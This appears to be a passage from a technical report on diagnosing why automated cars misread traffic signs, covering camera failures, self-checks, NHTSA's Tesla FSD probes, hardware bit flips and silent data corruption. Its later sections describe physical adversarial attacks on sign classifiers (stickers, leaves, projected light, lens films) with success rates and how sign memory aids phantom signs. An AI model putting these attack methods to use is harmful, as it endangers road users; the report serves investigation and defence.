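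The training also helped with undamaged pictures. The lowest error count fell from 82 in 12,570 pictures to none for the German collection, and from 46 in 1,159 to 9 for the Italian collection. So a manufacturer would have a reason to train this way even if its cameras never failed.

These gains probably overstate the improvement on the road. The team used different signs for training and testing but the same simulated failures for both. A network tested on one of the 36 smears of dirt had already been trained on thousands of other pictures with that smear. Real dirt forms far more patterns, and the study did not test the networks on any that were absent from their training.

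The two papers also give different explanations of what makes a network robust. Both used LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. In the first study, AlexNet coped best with several of the failures, and the team thought this was because it used features from all over the sign, so a single scratch could not hide them all. In the second study, the robust networks were those trained on damaged pictures, and they relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary networks used many weak ones. Perhaps both explanations are right for their own networks, but neither gives investigators a general rule for using the highlighted areas to recognise a vulnerable network.

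Better training also complicates attribution. A network that tolerates dirt keeps reading signs correctly as the lens gets dirtier, so the first misreading may come only when the camera is in very poor condition. The safety benefit outweighs this drawback, but the car then needs another way to detect the dirt. Atif and colleagues planned to add a separate detector that would discard images too damaged for the network to classify.

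### Good performance elsewhere is weak evidence

A car that was tracking traffic normally when it misread a sign may still have had a faulty camera, as experiments by Ceccarelli and Secci suggest. They applied simulated camera failures, in 130 configurations, to street pictures and ran six car-detection programs on them. They measured average precision, a score that is high when a program finds most of the cars and raises few false alarms.

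Some camera failures that were harmless for sign recognition were serious for car detection, and vice versa. Colour fringes barely affected the sign networks but generally severely reduced car detection. Most scratches and dirt patterns had little effect on most of the car detectors, although a broken lens was among the worst failures for signs. One likely reason is that a scratch across a street scene covers few of the cars, while in the sign experiment it lay across a close-up of the sign. Removing the colours cut the scores of most of the car detectors to below 10%, and none of the six had trained on pictures with altered colours. Sun flare cut one detector's score from 87% to 60% and another's from 89% to 57%, while the two detectors that used a pair of cameras, of which only one was faulty, lost at most 13 points.

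The same researchers also ran 2,700 test drives with a simulated self-driving car, one set with a working camera and the rest with camera failures. Some drives on a straight road succeeded even when the picture was completely black, because the car kept going and nothing was in the way. An uneventful drive is therefore poor evidence that the camera was working.

### How a car can check its own camera

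Neither the sign reading nor the rest of the drive reliably reveals a failing camera, so the car needs checks of the camera itself. Four kinds of check are relevant to a mismatch report, and each misses some faults.

**Blockage and soiling detection** looks for parts of the picture that don't look or change as a view of the road should. While the car is moving, the scene should change from frame to frame, so a patch that stays the same is probably on the lens. A patch with no sharp edges within it is also suspicious. Developers can also train a network to recognise soiled pictures, and Atif and colleagues suggested training one on their simulated failures. Such a network may miss kinds of damage that were not in its training data. The simpler methods have trouble telling a thin, even film on the lens from haze, because both lower contrast across the picture. They also need time to tell a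 dirty patch from an empty stretch of sky or snow. A small crack may cover too little of the picture to reach the alarm threshold, even if it lies over a distant sign.

**Calibration checks** test whether the camera has moved. On a straight road, the lane markings seem to meet at a point on the horizon, and if that point drifts from its usual place in the picture, the camera has probably moved. The car can also use its speed and steering to predict how fixed objects should move across the picture, then compare that with what the camera records. These checks do not detect wrong colours, noise or dead pixels. They can be slow on winding roads or where markings are missing, so the car may pass several signs after the camera moves before the alarm is raised. Some systems also keep correcting the camera's angle automatically. If the car overwrites the old values without logging the corrections,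 it erases the evidence that the angle was wrong when it read the sign.

**Frame counters and checksums** help detect faults that occur as the picture travels from the camera to the computer. The camera numbers its frames, so a repeated or missing number reveals a frozen or interrupted stream. It also sends a checksum, a short code calculated from the picture data, much like the software fingerprint. If the computer repeats the calculation and gets a different result, the data changed on the way. With a 32-bit checksum, random corruption has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing unnoticed. But the check covers only what happens after the camera calculates the checksum, so a picture taken through a cracked lens still gets a valid one. If the sensor freezes while the chip behind it keeps counting, the counter misses the fault because the same picture keeps arriving under new numbers.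 Comparing the pictures would reveal this, because random noise in a live sensor makes two identical frames very unlikely.

A camera can also send a known test pattern through its electronics and compare the result with the expected one. This could catch an image processor that skips colour reconstruction, but not a faulty lens, because the pattern doesn't pass through the lens.

**Stored trouble codes** are fault records that a mechanic can read in a workshop. The car can save one when a check fails, often with the mileage or other details of the moment. Codes remain available after the drive, but they cover only faults that the car's checks detect. Many systems also wait until a fault has lasted for some time or come back before they store its code permanently, so a patch of condensation that clears after two minutes may leave no code. Manufacturers may treat a blocked camera as a weather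 condition rather than a fault, and a workshop may erase the codes before anyone connects them with a mismatch report.

Like a self-test result, a fault code needs a timestamp. A "camera blocked" code is weak evidence if the log entry records only the month it occurred.

### When the check itself fails

Degradation detection is software that checks whether a camera's images are still good enough for the car to rely on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating weaknesses in Tesla's version. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection at the same time.

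On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Just Auto, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

NHTSA's closing summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. The conditions that concern the agency include glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

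Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it, though not necessarily by preventing a crash. Tesla did not expect a difference in the other six. In its notice opening the second phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated software. The agency did not yet know which cars had received it.

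The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying the relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A manufacturer with the same problem would struggle to count sign mismatches that involved a degraded camera. If its logs have no consistent label for that condition, a search will miss cases and the problem will seem rarer than it is.

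None of this shows how often degradation detection fails, because the agency collected crashes and not the occasions when the software gave a timely warning and nothing happened. These were also collisions in poor visibility, not misread signs, and the cameras may not have been defective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, defines reduced visibility by outside conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, as it can with wipers in rain or headlights in the dark. In a separate investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks, among other things, whether FSD accurately detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings and responds to them properly.

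The crashes are still relevant to a mismatch report because software that fails to detect glare hiding a car could presumably also fail to detect glare washing out a sign. A missing camera warning therefore does not prove that the camera had a clear view.

A late warning can also mislead an investigator. At 100 km/h, a car covers the last 60 metres before a sign in just over two seconds. If the software needs three seconds to recognise the glare, the warning appears after the car has read and passed the sign. This is another reason to report the first self-test after the misreading as well as the last one before it.

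In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert, for each type of condition. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how many visibility alerts each car generated before its crash, including those not meant for the driver. Those alerts would be valuable in a sign case because the driver would not have seen them and so could not report them.

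In the letter, NHTSA also demands background on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) takes this as a sign that the investigation is now aimed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. Radar can detect a vehicle through dust that blinds a camera, so it might have helped in crashes of this kind. It would help little with a misread sign because it cannot read what is printed there.

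Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data and the material on the radar document. The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether the detection software was defective.

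## How does a failing processor or memory change a sign reading, and can the vehicle tell?

A car can read a stop sign as "No Parking" even when the camera's picture is perfect, because its computer may store or calculate a number wrongly. Computers hold each number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. A particle from cosmic radiation, a worn chip, an unsteady power supply or an attacker who heats the memory can flip a bit. Most flipped bits never change a reading, but a few can make the car mistake one sign for another.

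### What one wrong bit does to a number

A neural network multiplies the values it gets from the image by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a raw score for each sign type. Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit records whether the number is positive or negative, eight hold an exponent, and 23 hold a fraction.

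The exponent bits of 0.5 are 01111110, or 126. The format subtracts 127, so the value is 2^-1. Flipping the first of those bits changes the exponent bits to 254 and the value to 2^127, while flipping the last fraction bit changes the value by only 2^-24.

| Stored number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Sign bit | -0.5 |
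| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Last fraction bit | A change of about 6 × 10^-8 |
| 1.5 (32-bit floating point) | Highest exponent bit | "Not a number", an error code |
| 3 (8-bit integer) | Sign bit | -125 |
| 3 (8-bit integer) | Lowest bit | 2 |

Suppose a network gives a stop sign raw scores of 6 for "Stop", 2 for "No Parking" and 0 for "Yield", and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the "No Parking" score. If one flipped bit changes that weight to 1.7 × 10^38, "No Parking" wins with a confidence of practically 100%, so a high confidence score is not evidence that the computer was working. If the weight's last fraction bit flips instead, the car still reads "Stop".

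Developers often convert the weights of networks for small onboard computers to 8-bit integers, which range from -128 to 127 and take less memory. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes a way to protect stored weights, states that flipping the bit in position j, counted from zero, changes the integer by 2^j. Flipping the sign bit, in position 7, therefore changes the weight by 128, half its range.

The change from 3 to -125 is smaller than it looks because the software multiplies each integer by a scale factor, chosen so that 127 stands for the largest weight in its group. If the largest weight is 0.5, then 3 stands for about 0.012 and -125 for about -0.49. In the example, such a flip might lower the "Stop" score from 6 to 5.5, still well above 2. Short integers rule out the astronomical values, but the remaining errors look like ordinary weights and are harder to notice.

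Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, simulated single bit flips in the stored numbers of a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene. In the 32-bit floating-point version, a flip changed the labels of 4.21% of the pixels on average, and a flip in the highest exponent bit changed about 35%. Removing redundant parts of the network raised the average to 6.16%. Converting the smaller network to integers then reduced the average to 0.76%.

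In the integer version, only the biases, which are constants the network adds to its sums, remained sensitive to bit flips. They were still 32 bits long, so one flip could move a bias by about a billion steps. The last layer has one bias for each class. In the floating-point version, flipping the highest exponent bit of a positive bias in that layer made the network always choose that class, while flipping the same bit of a negative bias made the network never choose it.

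A sign reader with the first kind of error would read every sign as "No Parking", which an investigator would notice from the next few readings. A sign reader with the second kind might never recognise a stop sign but read everything else correctly, which would look like the result of bad training.

### Why most errors disappear

Two common operations remove many wrong values before they reach the final scores. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest number in each small group. A wrong value is lost if it is negative or smaller than its neighbours, but an unusually large positive one survives both operations. Errors in the exponent bits are so dangerous because they can produce such large values.

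A wrong bit in the stored image usually matters even less, because it changes only one pixel, and a sign 90 pixels wide covers more than 6,000. If each colour has 256 brightness levels, the flip changes one colour in that pixel by at most 128 levels.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues did much of the early work on how hardware faults affect neural networks. They simulated four image networks in six number formats and injected 3,000 random faults, one per run, into each of the latches, the small storage cells that hold values during a calculation. In AlexNet with 16-bit numbers, pooling and ReLU removed about 84% of the errors before the last layer. Some of the remaining errors were serious, and in one example the network classified a truck as a bird.

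The number format strongly affected how often a fault changed AlexNet's answer. With a 32-bit format that could represent very large numbers, 7.19% of faults changed it. With another 32-bit format that had a narrow range, the share was about 240 times smaller. Faults also mattered less in a deeper network. A fault in the simulated chip's main buffer changed the answer about 70% of the time in a small five-layer network, but only 0.16% of the time in the deeper AlexNet. A manufacturer that uses a very small network to read signs may therefore need more protection for its memory.

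In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) list a traffic-sign classifier in which about one in 1,000 injected errors reached the output.

Such averages hide large differences between weights. *SANAI* found that the potential damage in one image network was concentrated in the top 1% of weights. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for choosing which faults to simulate, is likewise based on the observation that the effect of a bit flip depends strongly on the value it changes. It flips one bit at a time, as is common, although real faults can corrupt several at once.

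### From a wrong value to a wrong action

Even a misclassification may not change how the car drives. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a tool called DriveFI to inject 2,400 faults into the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's driving software in three simulated motorway scenarios. Of these, 1.9% silently altered a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. None caused a dangerous situation. Some objects stayed misclassified for up to eight frames, or about a second, but no misclassification changed a driving command.

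The team attributed this resilience mainly to the car combining several sensors and to new data soon replacing the old. Both help less with signs, because radar cannot read them and a car that stores a sign's type until it has passed the sign may keep a wrong reading long after the fault has gone.

Tests that inject random faults can also miss the worst cases, so a low average failure rate doesn't show that a system is safe from someone who can choose which bit to change and when. Jha and colleagues searched for the most harmful moments to corrupt an output of Baidu's driving software, such as the throttle command. They found 561 candidates, 460 of which led to a hazard in simulation. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) applies a similar search to the weights of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

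### One odd reading or a lasting fault

A permanent fault, unlike a transient one, lasts until a workshop replaces the part. How long the car misreads signs also depends on where the wrong value is stored.

| Location of the error | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| A pixel or an intermediate value | One wrong frame, then normal readings |
| A weight in working memory | Possible errors in every frame until the software reloads the weight |
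| A damaged circuit | Errors whenever a calculation depends on that circuit, even after a restart |

In the second case, a momentary disturbance has an effect that lasts until the computer is restarted, so a technician who restarts it before copying its memory destroys the evidence.

A damaged circuit may spoil only some readings. If a wire is stuck at 0, the result is wrong only when the wire should carry a 1. The car may therefore read most signs correctly but repeatedly misread one type, as it would with a model error. A replay test can distinguish a damaged circuit from a model error.

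According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics processors, permanent faults come from defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and ageing. Some faults appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a computer with such a fault could misread signs on the road and then pass every test in the workshop.

The hardest faults for an investigator are those that cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong value without reporting an error. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of a data-centre graphics processor, using more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 of the trials ended in silent corruption, while about 28,000 ended in a crash, a freeze or a detected error. Nearly half of the faults that had any effect therefore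 went unnoticed.

About half of the wrong values were zeros. Only 1% were infinity or "not a number", the two results that software can most easily recognise as errors. Of the other wrong values, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, so the usual experiments, which flip one bit, imitate this kind of fault poorly. The simulated chip was not a car computer, and it ran simple calculations such as additions and multiplications, so the results do not show how many sign readings would change.

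### Thirty-nine birds in a row

An experiment on a real chip shows how silent corruption can affect a classifier. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer board in a proton beam while it repeatedly classified ten images. In one block of 100 classifications, the first 61 answers were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", although the images kept changing and none showed a bird.

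Nothing else looked wrong. The program kept running and still produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The system log contained no related error, the power readings were normal, and the memory had passed a test just before the classifications began. The sequence stopped only when the block ended with a scheduled reload of the chip's configuration, so the fault could have lasted longer.

The wrong answers continued for about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 12 metres. As with a faulty iris, combining frames would not have helped during that time. The car's readings of other signs would be more useful, since a computer stuck on one answer also gives it for the next sign.

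The team saw one other case of wrong answers and seven interruptions that stopped the program. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation, and the board's main memory had no error correction, so these counts are a poor guide to how often a car would fail this way. Even with the complete log of the 100 answers, the team could not tell which component the fault began in.

### What the car can check

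A program that only checks whether the classifier is still running would have missed the 39 birds. Four other checks test for wrong values more directly.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Flipped bits in stored data | Wrong results from the processor | Typically one extra bit for every eight |
| Duplicated processors | Calculations on which they disagree | Wrong data that both receive | About double, or triple to correct errors as well |
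| Periodic self-tests | Lasting faults in the parts they test | Faults that come and go between tests | Some computing time |
| Range checks | Unusually large values in the network | Zeros and plausible wrong values | Very little |

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits calculated from the data and uses them to find and repair errors. It works very well when a single bit flips. In *Trikarenos* (2024), a test of a fault-tolerant chip in a neutron beam, error correction repaired all 18,786 memory errors. But if the processor calculates a wrong value and stores it, the extra bits match that value and the memory detects no error.

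The memory's error log can also be misleading. During Memon and colleagues' experiment, the log recorded a corrected error at the same address in nine blocks. That type of memory corrects the value it outputs but not the stored copy, so one flipped bit can produce a new log entry every time it is read. An investigator who counts the entries could mistake a single event for a failing chip.

Duplicated processors run the same steps in parallel and compare results. Two processors can detect a disagreement, and adding a third allows the two that agree to outvote the faulty one. The comparison also flags many errors that later steps in the network, such as pooling or ReLU, would have removed anyway. Duplication doesn't help if all the processors load the same corrupted weight.

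Tripling the whole computer is expensive, so *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes keeping three copies of only the critical weights and taking a majority vote. If those made up 1% of the weights, the two extra copies would add 2% to the network's size.

A self-test can only find faults in the parts it covers. The memory test in the proton experiment took 15 to 20 seconds and covered 0.5% of the memory. A car could instead send a picture of a known sign through the whole network once a second. At 24 milliseconds per picture, that would take 2.4% of the computing time. The car would need to alternate between at least two signs, because a network that always outputs "Stop" would pass every test with a stop sign.

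Li and colleagues tested a range check, which flags values outside a network's normal range. They ran each network without faults, recorded the normal values in every layer and allowed a 10% margin. The check caught 92.5% of the faults that changed an answer, but it also flagged harmless faults in just under 10% of all trials. If 1% of faults change the answer, 10,000 faults would produce about 90 alarms for harmful errors and 980 for harmless ones. An investigator could conclude from any of these alarms that the computer had malfunctioned, but not that the malfunction had changed the reading.

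Range checks would probably help little with 8-bit weights, for which -125 is as valid as 3. They would also miss the zeros that made up half the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulations. They are still worthwhile for floating-point networks. In their retrospective, Li and colleagues describe a tool called Ranger that pulls extreme values back into the normal range. It made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient with almost no loss of speed. A car that uses such a tool should log each correction, because correcting an error without logging it removes evidence that a chip is failing.

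### How often driving computers fail

According to the same retrospective, the strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires that transient faults in the main chip cause fewer than 10 failures per billion hours. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have fewer than four such failures a year. A transient fault in a chip that meets this limit is therefore very unlikely to explain a single odd reading. Unprotected chips can fail much more often. In the 2017 study, the main buffer of the simulated chip alone had a projected rate of 87 failures per billion hours when the chip ran the smallest network.

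Permanent defects can be far more common. In December 2024 Tesla decided to recall 239,382 vehicles because their computers could short-circuit when the car powered up. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) estimates that 2% had the defect, which is about 4,800 cars. A combination of certain hardware and software caused the defect, and cold weather could make it worse. Electrek's *Tesla issues recall on over 200,000 vehicles for the self-driving computer failure* reports that some computers failed in brand-new cars within a few miles.

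This fault was easy to notice because the rear-view camera display went blank. Tesla first saw a rise in computer replacements, and by the end of the month it had 887 warranty claims. Tesla's workshop instructions, *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025), base replacement largely on whether the car has logged any of four power-related alerts. This check makes sense for a short circuit, but a computer that miscalculates without triggering an alert could pass it.

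A software fault can look like a hardware failure. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 older cars in which the rear-view image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after power-up. The only cause was a software version, and an update fixed it without new parts.

A warning can point to the wrong part, as in Ford's recall of 254,640 vehicles (26V165; NHTSA, 2026). The module that processes camera images could reset unexpectedly and switch off driver-assistance features. This happened more often in dense cities, where the module had to track many moving objects at once, and drivers could see the message "front camera fault" (WardsAuto, 2026). Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* lists the module's software as a component involved, so a mechanic who trusted the message might have replaced a working camera.

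None of these recalls concerned a misread sign. A computer that occasionally misread a stop sign as "No Parking" would not blank the screen, and the car's owner would have little reason to file a warranty claim. Manufacturers could look for such computers by comparing cars with the same camera and network. If one car repeatedly misreads signs that the others read correctly, and cleaning and checking its camera makes no difference, its computer is worth testing.

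## What traces does deliberate manipulation leave?

Comparing cars also helps when somebody has caused a misreading on purpose. A patch on a stop sign can mislead any susceptible car that passes, while a film stuck over a camera misleads only the car that carries it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of attack as fixed to a location or bound to one vehicle. To judge which kind a case might be, an investigator can check whether other cars misread the same sign and whether the same car misread other signs.

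An attacker can interfere at five points between the sign and the classification:

| Where the attack enters | Cars affected | How long it lasts | What the saved image shows | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign | Any passing car with a susceptible network | Until somebody removes the object | The object, moving with the sign | Graffiti, damage, a stuck leaf |
| The light between sign and camera | Cars that pass while the light is on | As long as the attacker keeps it up | A flare, a shadow, false colours or a projected shape | Sun glare, tree shadows |
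| The lens or the glass in front of it | One car | Until somebody cleans or repairs it | A fixed pattern, a shifted view, or streaks near bright lights | Wear, dirt, a knocked camera |
| The sensor's electronics | Cars very close to the transmitter | As long as the transmitter is on | Dots, coloured stripes or bands | Sensor noise, banding, a bad cable |
| The computer's memory | One car | Usually until the software reloads the data | A normal picture | A bit flip from radiation or a worn chip |

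A fault-mimicking attack has the same observable effects as a possible component fault. Attacks on the lens, electronics and memory can mimic faults well because they disturb the same parts as wear and accidents. A sticker on a sign mimics a broken camera poorly, although it can pass for ordinary vandalism.

### Stickers on the sign

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Earlier researchers had fooled networks mostly by altering digital images. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) reports that Eykholt's team found simulated distortions too limited and designed its stickers around real changes in angle, distance and lighting. The network was a small research model, and the team did not test the stickers on a commercial car.

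Stickers on a sign leave good evidence because they appear in the saved frames, and a road crew can photograph them until somebody takes them down. The camera works properly throughout. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, leaves out altered objects of this kind because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. An investigator who finds a clean, sharp picture of a sign with stickers on it can therefore concentrate on the sign and the network.

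### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues tested how well such patterns work on four cars that people can buy, from the 2023 and 2024 model years and some of the best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers chose three published methods for hiding signs, one of them by Eykholt's team, and rebuilt all three because none of the original teams had released its code. They designed each attack against two publicly available networks, since an outsider can't inspect the network inside a commercial car. They then printed the patterns, fixed them to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, and drove the cars towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display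 the sign when its driver needed it.

| Car and sign | Attacks tried | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |

Overall, 6.67% of the attacks worked, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attacks weren't designed for. But the two attacks that fooled Car 2 did so in all three runs. One of them used the Eykholt team's method, which had the lowest published success rate of the three methods, 18.9%. A low average is therefore poor evidence that a particular patch is harmless to a particular car.

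The results also limit what an investigator can learn from other cars. Cars 1 and 2 both recognise stop signs, but the two patterns that reliably hid the sign from Car 2 had no effect on Car 1. Even if ten other cars read a sign correctly, it may still carry a patch that makes an eleventh misread it, particularly if the eleventh is a different model. The most useful comparisons are with cars that have the same camera and network version, but even these can produce different readings if they approached in different light or from a different angle.

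Wang and colleagues ran each test only three times, on sunny afternoons at low speed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five possible brands, although the team tested one model from each of four. The signs stood on a roof where no map would list them, which strengthens the tests because map data could not have countered an attack.

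### How a car's memory of signs helps some attacks

The low success rate may be partly due to the way cars store signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, while Car 1 did not.

This makes it harder to hide a sign, because one moment of correct recognition is enough for the car to store it. It makes it easier to create a phantom sign, because one moment of wrong recognition is also enough. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. The chances of success for the whole approach are then:

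hiding a sign: x^m

creating a phantom sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of the approach to a sign. It would hide a real sign in all five stretches on about 3% of approaches, but would create a phantom sign in at least one stretch on about 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to frames from outdoor tests with printed stop-sign attacks. The three hiding methods worked in 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames on average against the networks they were designed for. Taking the car's memory into account lowered these rates to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The phantom-sign attack that matches the second method had a calculated success rate of 87.6%. These are calculations from single frames, so they show what memory would probably do. The team did not measure phantom signs on the four cars.

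Because a car can keep a sign reading in memory, an investigator needs the image in which the reading first appeared. If the car detects a phantom sign for one second and keeps the reading for the next ten, an image saved as it passes the spot may show an empty verge. A report that saves only the latest image could make a successful attack look like a computer fault.

In the "No Parking" example, the car reads one sign as another. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, but they explain why the result would depend on the software. If later readings can't replace a stored one, the car keeps its first reading, made at long range when the sign is small in the picture. If they can, the car keeps its last reading of a speed limit, but it might show the driver the right and wrong signs alternately or together as they approach a stop sign. An investigator therefore has to know whether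 later readings replace earlier ones before choosing a frame to examine.

### A leaf instead of a sticker

An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion could use an object that might have landed on the sign by itself. Etim tested this with fallen leaves. Unlike a sticker, which someone obviously put there, a leaf on a stop sign could have come from the nearest tree.

Etim used a computer to lay a maple, oak or poplar leaf over photographs of five American signs. The program tried a grid of positions, eight angles and several sizes, and kept the version that the network misread with the highest confidence. The network was a small one of the type Eykholt's team had used, and was trained on 16 kinds of sign.

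It misread 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf:

| Sign | Leaves that caused a misreading | What the network read |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | None | Yield |
| Stop | Maple only | Pedestrian crossing (59%) |
| Turn right | All three | Pedestrian crossing, signal ahead or added lane (38% to 63%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | All three | Signal ahead (78% to 82%) |
| Merge | All three | Pedestrian crossing (about 97%) |

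The experiment shows that a natural shape can be enough to cause a confident error, but it is weak evidence about real leaves on roads, because Etim used one photograph of each sign and no physical leaf or car. The leaves were also large. The smallest listed size was a square patch covering 10% of the sign's area, or about 22 centimetres across on a standard American stop sign. The largest, at 50%, would be almost half a metre across, which is unlikely for a maple leaf.

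The wind rarely blows a leaf onto the worst part of a sign, but investigators only see the leaves that caused a misreading, because harmless ones don't trigger mismatch reports. A leaf in exactly the wrong place is therefore not suspicious on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 signs have a leaf stuck to them one autumn, and that one leaf in 1,000 causes a misreading. That gives 100 reports with a leaf in exactly the wrong place, even though no attacker was involved.

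If a leaf on the sign caused the misreading, the saved image may be the only evidence left, because wind can blow the leaf away before a road crew arrives. If the crew does find the leaf, glue on its back would be far more informative than its position. A leaf from a species that doesn't grow nearby would be weaker evidence of manipulation than glue, since lorries and wind can carry leaves from elsewhere.

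### In the light between sign and camera

An attacker can also leave the sign untouched and change the light that reaches the camera. He and colleagues list published attacks that use laser patterns, flickering LEDs, projected images and infrared reflections off signs. Etim's review of earlier work adds shadows and torchlight. In one attack that He and colleagues describe, researchers placed a lens flare over a traffic sign in the picture, which made the network misclassify the sign.

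*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) shows that an attacker can project patterns into a camera from a distance to create objects in its image or alter existing ones. The method exploits two ordinary properties of cameras. Bright light reflects between the pieces of glass in a lens and forms faint extra images, called ghosts. Automatic exposure then adjusts for the bright light, which darkens the rest of the picture.

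Most of these attacks need equipment that is active when the car passes. Once the attacker switches it off, the sign, camera and computer are as they were before, and a later inspection finds nothing.

The saved frames are therefore the main evidence. How closely a manipulation in them resembles natural conditions depends on the type of light. A deliberate flare can look like one from the sun, but the sun's position is known for any time and place. If a frame shows a flare but no sun, headlight or street lamp was in the right direction, an investigator has reason to look for another source. A shadow is harder to assess because whatever cast it, such as a branch or a parked van, may have since moved.

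As Xiao and colleagues explain, very strong light can push a sensor to its maximum output. The affected part of the picture then turns white. A faulty iris can produce a similar picture, but the fault would usually still be there at the next sign, while the light affects only the frames in which it shines into the lens.

People can't see infrared light, but some camera sensors register it. After an infrared attack, the occupant may truthfully report that the stop sign looked normal, while the camera image shows a bright or oddly coloured patch on it. A failing colour filter could also cause strange colours, but it would normally affect other parts of the picture and the next sign as well.

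### On the lens

An attacker who tampers with the lens needs access to the car at some point, but doesn't have to be there when the car misreads a sign. The simplest method is to put a translucent sticker with a printed pattern on the lens. He and colleagues point out that the drawback for the attacker is that the pattern shows up in every picture and a routine inspection would find an unexplained sticker on the camera.

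Calipari and colleagues of the Technical University of Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security, in August 2026. The abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes a film that bends light by a fixed angle, so that a camera covered with it looks in a different direction from the one the car assumes. The film also works on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) notes that an attacker has to place the film over the sensor by hand, but these sensors are within reach from outside the car.

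The team tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A 20-degree shift seriously disrupted the camera's lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the car's own movement. The car could have steered into the opposite lane. The film had only a minor effect on how confidently the software detected objects, but the software put them in the wrong places.

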